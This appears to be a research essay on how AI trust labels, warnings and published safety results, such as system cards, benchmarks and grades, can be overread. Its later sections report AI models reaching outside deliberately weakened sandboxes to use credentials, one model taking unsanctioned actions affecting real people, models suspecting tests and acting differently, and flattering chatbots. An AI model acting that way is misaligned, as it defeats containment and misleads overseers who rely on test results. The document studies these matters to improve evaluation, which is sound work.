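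Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people about what the label meant to them. Eleven indicated that the definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, as did nine for "data protection" and eight for "reliability". Only two did so for "fair user interaction", which includes treating all users equally and not using their data to charge them different prices. Most would have misjudged that part of the audit from its name, but the counts don't show whether they had expected more than the auditors checked or just something different. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

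### Labels for trustworthiness in general

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found larger effects in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company whose AI system, MyJob, decided whom to interview. Some of them, chosen at random, saw a certification label for "trustworthy AI" with an explanation. In the second experiment, a third group saw a version of the label that also listed seven principles from a European Commission expert group.

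Participants then rated MyJob on seven-point scales. The researchers measured "cognitive trust" with statements such as "MyJob is competent" and "affective trust" with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". The table shows the increase in each rating compared with the group that saw no label.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
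|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second | (same) | With seven principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third | 846 | With seven principles | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The simple label had about twice as much effect in the second experiment as in the first, although the scenario and recruitment method were the same. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, so something the researchers did not identify almost certainly affected the results. The third experiment is probably the best guide to the size of the effect because its participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Most participants in the first two were young adults living in Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages.

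In the third experiment, some participants rated AI systems for job and university applications, and others rated systems that recommended music and television series. The label had about the same effect in both cases. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may treat a label as a general sign of credibility and assume that the certifiers have already taken any serious risks into account. Participants who assumed this would be overreading the label if the certifier had not examined those risks. The researchers could have tested this by asking participants whether they thought the certifiers had checked MyJob's hiring decisions.

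It is unclear whether the rise in affective trust shows overreading. One of the six statements averaged into this score describes the software as caring, which no audit could establish, but the published average does not show how much agreement with that statement changed. Some participants may also have been repeating a word from the label, since one of the expert group's seven principles is "societal and environmental well-being". Others may have taken the statement to mean that the system's makers had considered applicants' interests.

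A bigger problem is that the label certified so much. Participants in the third experiment read that it meant a system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy", so anyone who concluded that MyJob was trustworthy had inferred roughly what the label stated. The longer label may have increased trust further because it gave people more reasons to trust MyJob, or because a longer list looked more impressive. The researchers did not ask participants what any of the seven principles meant.

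### Systems without the label

The third experiment also tested for spillover from a labelled system to an unlabelled one. Some participants rated a labelled system and then an unlabelled one, while the others rated two unlabelled systems. Cognitive trust in the second system averaged 3.92 among people who had rated a labelled system first and 4.21 among the others. Affective trust was also slightly lower (3.53 against 3.66), but that difference could be due to chance.

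Participants read in the description of every unlabelled system that it "has not received a certification label", so they did not have to notice that the label was missing, and some may have suspected that the system had failed the audit. Outside an experiment, most uncertified products would simply have no label, and many customers would never think about it. The spillover might therefore be smaller in practice.

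Both groups read this statement about the second system, so it cannot by itself explain why their ratings differed. The group that also saw the labelled system may have judged the second one more harshly because they were comparing the two. But only that group had read that a panel of experts verified the label's criteria, which would make the lack of a label seem more significant. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and it would be fairly sensible to judge a system more harshly for lacking such a label.

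The spillover was nearly two fifths as large as the increase in cognitive trust in the labelled system, compared with about a fifth for the German labels on AI-generated images. If both effects were as large in a real market as in the experiment, a label carried by fewer than about a quarter of AI systems would lower average trust in the competence of AI systems. De Almeida and colleagues present labels as a way to increase AI adoption, but a rare label might reduce it overall.

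### The issuer's reputation

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in AI systems. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

This could help explain why de Almeida and colleagues found an effect. In their third experiment, participants read that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label, so they had some reason to trust the issuer. The Swiss survey also suggests that people care who issues a label. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award one, 49 per cent of participants named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and only 5 per cent a company. However, some people may be inclined to trust both institutions and AI systems, so researchers would have to show the same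 seal with randomly assigned issuer names to measure the effect of the issuer itself.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) mentions a "trust tipping point" as another possible reason for the mixed results. On this account, a label raises trust in a system people doubt, but adds nothing once they already trust it enough. This fits the Swiss survey, in which people initially trusted high-stakes uses less and the label raised their trust in those uses more. It fits less well with the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, in which the stakes made no clear difference to the label's effect.

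Trust ratings may also miss effects on behaviour. The subtitle of the robo-advisor study raises the possibility that formal verification is irrelevant to people's stated trust "yet decisive for investment behavior". Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. If people invest more because of such a proof, they may be overreading it, since software can meet its specification and still give poor investment advice.

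Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants understood verification seals the least of the different kinds of seal, although verification was what they most wanted for AI systems. A person who wants a check without knowing what it involves might easily assume that it covers whatever worries them. They might also ignore a seal they don't understand, so poor comprehension alone doesn't show that people overread seals.

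### Ratings with several levels

A pass-or-fail label does not show how well a system did. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) tested labels that rated data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. The 102 participants first rated their trust in a smart fridge and a voice assistant without labels, each shown only as an icon. They then learned about the labels and rated their trust in the same products at each of the three levels.

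Trust rose with the level on the label. Someone who understood the label perfectly would respond the same way, because better privacy is a good reason to trust a voice assistant more. The experiment therefore shows that people noticed and used the levels, but not that they read too much into them.

Each participant saw some labels in words and others as a traffic-light graphic. The words produced more trust and less anxiety, although both formats conveyed the same information, so some of the trust must have depended on the presentation. But we cannot tell whether the words made people too trusting or the graphic made them too cautious. Although the words produced more trust, participants would pay a larger premium for a better-rated product when the labels were graphic.

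Before seeing any labels, participants trusted the products about as much as they later trusted products with an intermediate rating. Pfeuffer calls this initial trust unjustified because participants had no information about privacy. But guessing that an unknown product is average is often reasonable. A researcher would need to know how real fridges and voice assistants would score before calling the guess too generous.

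In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 people and a single traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. This time participants learned about the labels before rating anything, and unlabelled products appeared among the labelled ones. They still rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light.

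These participants behaved differently from the buyers in Lizzeri's model, who assume that anything without a certificate is of the lowest quality. If real customers also gave unlabelled products the benefit of the doubt, a company that expected a red light would do better not to apply. A voluntary rating scheme would then give people little warning about the worst products. The participants in de Almeida and colleagues' experiment may have been less forgiving because they read an explicit statement that a system was uncertified.

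Pfeuffer also tested something close to a halo effect. Participants later rated the logos of the products' invented brands, and they did not rate a logo more highly if its product had carried a green light. This suggests the good impression from the label did not spread to the brand. However, participants had seen each of the 16 unfamiliar logos only once and may not have remembered which label went with it.

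### Disclaimers that might reassure

Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers can increase trust, because some people take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty rather than as a warning. In the study, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had no disclaimer, one at the end, or one in a banner at the top.

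Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end, 3.26 for the banner and 3.12 for no disclaimer. These differences were not statistically significant. Participants who saw no disclaimer still reported a moderate influence, which casts doubt on whether the question measured influence.

Todkar's claim that disclaimers raise confidence is based on answers to open-ended questions, such as one respondent's remark that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Todkar reports no comparison of trust in passages with and without disclaimers, which would be needed to show the effect. Participants gave the AI passages an average trust rating of 3.84 out of 5, but this was not overconfidence if the passages were accurate.

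The idea is still plausible, because readers of the longer audit report in Hatherly and colleagues' experiment also seem to have formed a better impression of the audit from text that partly described its limits. Testing it for AI would require a larger experiment that compared the same answers with and without a disclaimer, including some answers the researchers knew to be wrong.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

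In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with a working chatbot. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. The final sample was 2,610 people, who had each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with this chatbot.

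The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions, which differed only in the banner above the chat:

- no banner
- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The shorter warning reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations, and reduced its perceived objectivity and trust in its performance by 0.11 each. It also made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. The longer warning had similar effects.

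After the conversation, participants said whether they had been in the right and whether they planned to try to repair the conflict. Neither warning reliably changed these answers. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings can change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain. Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest improvement that would matter. They planned to conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded an improvement that large. For people's belief that they were in the right, the estimated reductions were 0.08 and 0.09, but the intervals extended to 0.19 and 0.20, so the researchers could not rule out a meaningful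 benefit from either warning. For the intention to repair the conflict, they could rule it out for the longer warning but narrowly could not for the shorter one.

The estimated 0.09 reduction in the chatbot's influence is also not much smaller than the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity. Only the fall in objectivity was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the warnings affected the two differently. The data rule out a large reduction in the chatbot's influence, but not a small one.

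Earlier experiments had found that flattering chatbots make people less willing to repair conflicts. In this experiment everyone used the flattering chatbot and no comparison group used a more balanced one, so the researchers could not calculate what share of the chatbot's influence a warning removed.

This experiment tested a warning rather than an assurance, but it has an advantage over most of the label experiments. The researchers knew how the chatbot behaved because they had instructed it to take the user's side, so participants who considered it highly objective were mistaken.

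### Why higher trust need not be excessive trust

In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, the label was associated with an increase in average cognitive trust in MyJob from 4.27 to 5.06. Neither figure can be right or wrong, because MyJob is fictional and has no record of choosing good or bad candidates. For a real system that chose candidates fairly and well, 5.06 might be too low, while 4.27 might already be too high for one that discriminated against women.

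Pfeuffer (2026) acknowledges that the study deliberately used hypothetical products, to separate how trustworthy a product seems from how trustworthy it is, and that the label's three levels did not correspond to any formal criteria. This was a sensible way to test whether people respond to a traffic-light label, but it cannot show whether they respond too much.

Even with a real system, an experiment can detect overreading only if the label certifies something narrower than what people might infer. Researchers knew the padlock covered only the connection, so they could tell that people overread it. A "trustworthy AI" label leaves much less room for overreading. If a certifier gave that label to an unsafe system, people who believed it would be misled by a false certificate, even if they had read it carefully.

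Researchers also need to ask what people think the label means. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how participants understood the label. Two participants could have given the same trust rating even if one thought the label meant that the government had approved MyJob and the other thought it meant that MyJob made few mistakes. The table shows which of these elements the main experiments included.

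| Study | Signal | Asked what the signal meant | Facts about the system to compare with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Data, reliability and fairness criteria | In 12 interviews | No |
| de Almeida and colleagues | General trustworthiness | No | No |
| Pfeuffer (2025) | Data security and privacy | No | No |
| Pfeuffer (2026) | General trustworthiness | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warning about flattery | No | Yes |

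Two other experiments let people see how an AI system performed. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, found that evidence of well-labelled training data made the data seem more credible, which increased trust in the AI. This did not happen when the system showed bias, so participants seem not to have relied on the quality of the data when they could see a problem.

In the second experiment, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*, it compared certified with uncertified systems and reliable with unreliable ones. Before using the system, participants trusted a certified one more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, the system's reliability had the strongest influence on their trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect.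 When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations, which reduced their trust.

The certificate also led people to follow correct advice more often, especially from an unreliable system. This is a better measure than trust because each piece of advice was either right or wrong. But people would also follow more correct advice if the certificate simply made them follow all advice more often. To know whether it improved their judgement, researchers must also measure how often people followed wrong advice.

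Experience seems to correct the effect of a certificate, but this may not apply to many questions of AI safety. A user can sometimes see that an AI has misidentified bacteria, but is unlikely to discover that a hiring system rejects women more often or that a chatbot would help someone else build a weapon. When people cannot observe the relevant behaviour, their first impression of a label may last much longer.

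### How to test for overreading

A better experiment would put a true but narrow label on a real AI system whose accuracy researchers had already measured. For example, a system that answers general knowledge questions might carry a label stating that auditors had confirmed that it encrypts users' data. If the label led participants to expect more accurate answers, they would be reading more into it than it certified.

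That expectation could still be reasonable if careful companies were more likely both to encrypt data and to build accurate systems. To remove this possibility, the researchers could run a real audit on systems chosen by lottery, all of which passed, and explain this to participants. The label would then provide no information about accuracy.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to see the system with no label, with the label, or with the label and a qualifier such as "the auditors did not test whether the answers are correct". A fourth group could see a meaningless badge, to test whether any official-looking mark has the same effect. Participants would answer each question themselves, see the AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. They would earn money for correct final answers, so excessive trust would reduce their earnings.

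Afterwards, participants would estimate how many of 100 answers the AI gets right. If the true figure is 70, and people estimate 71 on average without the label and 79 with it, the label would have added eight points of unfounded confidence. Researchers could then check whether people with the label also accepted more wrong answers. The label might lead people to accept more correct answers too, so researchers would compare the two groups' earnings to see whether the overall effect was harmful.

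The researchers would ask participants to explain the label in their own words only at the end, since asking earlier would draw attention to it. They should also run versions with and without feedback after each question on whether the AI was right. The version without feedback would be closer to safety problems that users cannot observe.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If each participant judged one wrong answer, and the label raised the share accepting it from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer people if each participant judged several answers.

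The explanations would also help researchers choose a remedy. If only people who thought the auditors had tested accuracy accepted more wrong answers, a clear qualifier should help. It probably wouldn't help if people who described the label correctly accepted just as many.

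## What published AI safety results certify and how they are presented

Most of the label experiments used imaginary AI systems, but developers of real ones already publish much about safety. With each major release they usually issue a system card, a long document that describes the model and the tests they ran on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported three findings from its system card that people could easily repeat out of context. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as "low". The model's outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other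 recent Claude models did.

### The sandbox figure

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Sandboxes sometimes have flaws, so Anthropic builds some with deliberate weaknesses to see what its models do. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

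Mythos 5.2's result corresponds to about 56 scenarios. If Anthropic ran each scenario once, chance alone could easily have put the result anywhere from 2.3 to 3.9 per cent. The test therefore does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves better than Opus 5.5, but its improvement on Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance.

| | What the 3.1 per cent covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos 5.2, around its release in November 2026 | Later versions and other companies' models |
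| Behaviour | Using credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Exploring outside without using anything, and unrelated faults such as dishonesty |
| Scenarios | More than 1,800 test scenarios | Tasks and weaknesses that the testers did not think of |
| Conditions | Sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses | How often real sandboxes have such weaknesses |

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), only approved organisations can use Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Fable's users can learn something about the model from the sandbox result, but not how well those safeguards work.

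The 3.1 per cent figure applies to test sessions that had a hole with something useful behind it, but someone might read it as the chance that the model breaks out during an ordinary working session. If one real session in 1,000 has a comparable hole, and the model behaves there as it did in the test, it would use outside material in 31 of every million sessions, not the 31,000 that the misreading implies. Nobody outside the companies knows how common such holes are, so the true number could be well above or below 31.

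Later in November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described a more detailed test that Anthropic now runs on new models before deployment. Siren has 26 types of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. In each scenario, the model gets a routine software task, and something that would help, such as a password, is just outside the sandbox. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

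Siren separately counts reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and "misaligned use", meaning use that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. For each model, the broadest measure gives a rate at least 13 times that of the narrowest. A writer could truthfully report either that the newest models leave their sandboxes in a quarter of tests or that they misbehave in about one test in a hundred, and the two reports would give readers very different impressions.

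The results also depend on the instructions. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, every model became 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside it. In five of the six models, the rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points. These percentages may not hold for a company that gives its agents different instructions.

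### How the figures changed in the retelling

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) includes the limitation "in controlled testing" in its summary but not in its headline. People who saw only the headline could have thought Anthropic had counted escapes in real use.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED article saying that the newest models "fell for the honeypot" between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent of the time. The models had reached outside the sandbox in at least a fifth of cases, but a reader of those figures could reasonably conclude that they stayed inside it in 98 or 99 per cent. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, prevented this mistake by explaining that the low figures cover only the most serious category. The article also reports Anthropic's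 warning that the results are not probabilities of harm in real use.

Faisal also calls Siren one of the checks that every new Claude model "must pass before deployment". O'Rahilly and Kaviani write only that the test helps Anthropic identify behaviour that might be concerning and decide what to address, and they mention no pass mark. Faisal's phrase may just be loose wording, but it presents a measurement as an approval, and a reader who trusted it would believe that Anthropic withholds models that do badly.

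### What "low" refers to

Anthropic's risk rating covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It does not summarise the sandbox test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring would probably prevent the worst outcomes. It also lists reasons the rating could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

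A model can have a "low" risk rating and still do badly on things that matter to its users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of a catastrophe arising from the model's own aims as low. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one comparison, which tested the models as agents without the additional safeguards used in products. The two results are consistent because malicious requests reflect a user's aims, and most would not lead to a catastrophe. But a customer who took "low" to mean that the model was generally safe would have overread the rating.

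The meaning of "low" has also changed. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, the summary of its system card described the alignment risk as "low". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the detailed assessment later in the card. In September, Anthropic deliberately moved the rating back to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, explaining that disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. "Low" sounds reassuring, but readers could not tell from the word alone that the rating had worsened.

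In one of those disclosures, on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. The harm was not catastrophic, so it did not prove the earlier "very low" rating wrong. But anyone who had read that rating as a prediction that the model would not harm outsiders would have been mistaken.

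Ratings of this kind also depend on judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many system cards, describes the process in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) as collecting a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold, though usually with good results. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that Mythos 5.2 had low misalignment risk and fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted to know what result would have crossed that threshold. Without this information, readers cannot tell how far below the threshold a model is.

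Mowshowitz also disagreed with the card's verdict that the model had not crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier METR, a non-profit evaluator, had estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Someone who relied on the system card alone would have missed Anthropic's statement, in an amended securities filing on 10 November, the day after the release, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

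Other statements in system cards certify only that somebody looked for a problem. In the card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. How reassuring this statement is depends on the searchers' skill and how long they spent. A hurried reader could easily remember it as "Fable cannot be jailbroken".

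Some figures could support opposite conclusions. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could mean that the safeguards now stop fewer harmless requests or that they let more dangerous ones through. The number of blocks does not show which, so Anthropic's claim has to rest on separate tests with dangerous requests.

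### A model that suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its results may be a poor guide to real use. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the system card, based on transcripts from an automated audit. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that awareness of being in a test seemed to have shaped a specific choice. Of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 43 per cent scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5.

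The UK AI Security Institute reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 per cent of test cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures need not conflict, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. But a headline could present either one as the share of tests that the model recognised.

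Neither figure shows how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and cheema complains that the card offers almost no estimate of this. A simple calculation shows why it matters for the sandbox result. Suppose the model suspected a test in a share s of the scenarios and never used outside material in those. All its lapses must then have happened in the remaining scenarios, where its rate would be

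3.1% / (1 − s)

If s were 43 per cent, the rate when the model suspected nothing would be 5.4 per cent. If s were 96 per cent, it would be 78 per cent. These are limits, not estimates, because both values of s come from other tests and the calculation makes the extreme assumption that the model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious. So 3.1 per cent could be close to the rate when the model suspects nothing, or far below it.

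The test could also overstate the rate in real use. In the WIRED article, O'Rahilly mentioned experiments suggesting that Claude behaves more responsibly when it believes a scenario is real, and the same may be true of Mythos 5.2 in sandboxes.

### Grades, certificates and the CE mark

Most people will never open a system card, but other organisations offer simpler safety ratings. In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, introduced the AILuminate benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a method of scoring the answers. AILuminate sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and uses other AI models to decide which of the chatbot's answers break the rules. The chatbot then receives one of five grades: Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent.

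Every grade except Excellent compares the chatbot with a reference system built from openly available models. Excellent requires that fewer than 0.1 per cent of answers break the rules. A chatbot is graded Good if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad answers as the reference, and Fair if it gives 1.5 to 3 times as many. If the reference gives bad answers to 2 per cent of the prompts, a chatbot that does the same is Good. If MLCommons adopted a reference with a rate of 1 per cent, the unchanged chatbot would drop to Fair.

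MLCommons warned in the documentation for an early version of its safety benchmark that an excellent result does not show that a model is safe, only that the test did not find critical weaknesses. The grade also covers only written prompts sent one at a time. It may not apply when the model receives images or speech, or can search the web, because safety results can differ in those uses. These limits are described in the documentation, but a customer may see only the word "Good".

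A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to an organisation, not a model. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a working management system for AI, which includes assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, auditing itself and correcting faults. The certificate names the activities it covers. Two certified companies can accept very different levels of risk as long as each follows its own documented process, and the auditor does not measure how often either company's chatbot gives dangerous advice.

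Under the international rules for certification bodies, a company with a certified management system may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. The rule applies only to the mark, so a company may still mention its certificate on a web page that advertises its chatbot.

CE marking will apply to AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. By adding the mark, the provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own system and needs no outside approval. The European Commission warns in its general guidance on CE marking that the mark does not mean that the EU or any other authority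 has approved a product as safe. People who know that the law requires the mark could easily mistake it for official approval.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, the CE mark could also mislead people because some medical devices that contain AI already carry an identical mark under the medical device rules. A patient who had heard about the AI Act might think such a device had met requirements that do not yet apply to it.

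### The scope of outside evaluations

Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to make a model look good, but their results are also narrow. When the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, it said the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe. The institute tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, over a limited period.

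The exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs shows how much test conditions matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard in such tests at the time but no longer is. The cyberattack safeguards used in Anthropic's public products were off.

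With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. Applying any of these figures to ordinary users of Fable 5 would be overreading, because they had the same model with the safeguards on and mostly gave it other kinds of work. The result still matters even though it came from a test, because the actions affected people outside the test.

METR publishes "time horizons", which people can easily misunderstand. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for ten hours or reliably finish a day's work. It would fail about half the tasks of that length, and most of METR's tasks involve software.

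Developers can also cite an evaluator in a way that suggests it examined more than it did. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's tests had "produced findings consistent with" its own assessment. The sentence refers only to the risk from automating AI research, but a reader who skimmed the summary might assume that METR had endorsed all of Anthropic's ratings. "Consistent with" is also a weak claim, because inconclusive findings would be consistent with many assessments.

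METR later judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had used internal data for its own estimate in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers know that an outside group examined the evidence, but they cannot examine most of it themselves.

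### What researchers and benchmark developers report

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They classified 170 (81 per cent) as testing only known risks with prepared prompts, and only two as looking for unforeseen dangers. In 166 (79 per cent), the main or only result was the proportion of answers that passed or failed, which counts a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for the levels.

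Yu and colleagues argue that people in the field describe resistance to a particular set of prompts as if it were safety in general. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34 per cent) came with a statement of which risks they did not cover. A careful reader of the other 138 would have had to work out the limits alone.

They used Claude 3 Haiku to illustrate the gap between a score and a risk. For each type of harmful request, they multiplied the share the model failed to refuse in a benchmark by how common such requests were in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table applies their formula to their data.

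| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Not refused, per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, about 11,500 and 1,200 per million, but these do not follow from their own figures and are probably errors. Correcting them strengthens the paper's main point. The model failed to refuse violent requests about nine times as often as requests about self-harm, but the table's estimates of unrefused requests differ by a factor of about 800. Violence also looks like the biggest problem on the benchmark, but in real use there would be almost six times as many unrefused requests for sexual content. The calculation assumes that the model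 refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's prompts. It also ignores severity, although one answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of the others.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. It also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

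People who build benchmarks share some of these doubts. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with five developers of safety benchmarks. One interviewee feared that benchmarks could give AI model developers "a false sense" of safety, because many the interviewee had seen were "quite lacking". Another thought it was generally unclear what a good or bad score meant, except that a company could use a good one to say "oh, my product is okay". He suspected that companies often publish benchmarks as publicity.

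The developers who worked in industry based their own safety decisions on deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, records of real use and user complaints, not on published benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than their opinions because it shows what they trust when a mistake would have serious consequences. But internal tests may simply suit a company's own product better, so their choice does not prove that public benchmarks are worthless.

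It can even be unclear what counts as a correct answer. One participant who had built a mental health benchmark found that clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which responses were harmful. He needed many training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get acceptable agreement. A reader who sees that a chatbot gave harmful answers 4 per cent of the time would not know that experts had disagreed about what to count.

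None of this shows that readers overread AI safety results. Yu and colleagues examined benchmarks, not the people who use them. Li and colleagues spoke to only five people, whom they found through social media and their own professional networks. The worry about a false sense of safety was about AI developers, who probably understand benchmarks better than the public does. Li and colleagues' participants also had little evidence about readers. One had put a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but did not know whether anyone was using it.

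## How AI evaluation results and safety labels should be worded and shown

Anyone who publishes an AI safety result must decide how to present it, though hardly anyone has studied how the public reads such results. They could warn about failures and show no positive mark, name what they checked, or widen the check to cover what people infer from the result. They could also replace a simple pass with grades or layers of information, or write only for experts. Regulators of environmental claims and internet-connected devices have already tried versions of several of these options.

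### Warnings without a positive mark

Chrome now gives encrypted pages a neutral icon and unencrypted ones a warning. The main advantage of this approach is that users see no safety mark they could overread. Warnings can also change behaviour, as the full-page warning did in the bank experiment. A regulator could in the same way leave AI systems that passed its tests unmarked and require a warning on those that failed.

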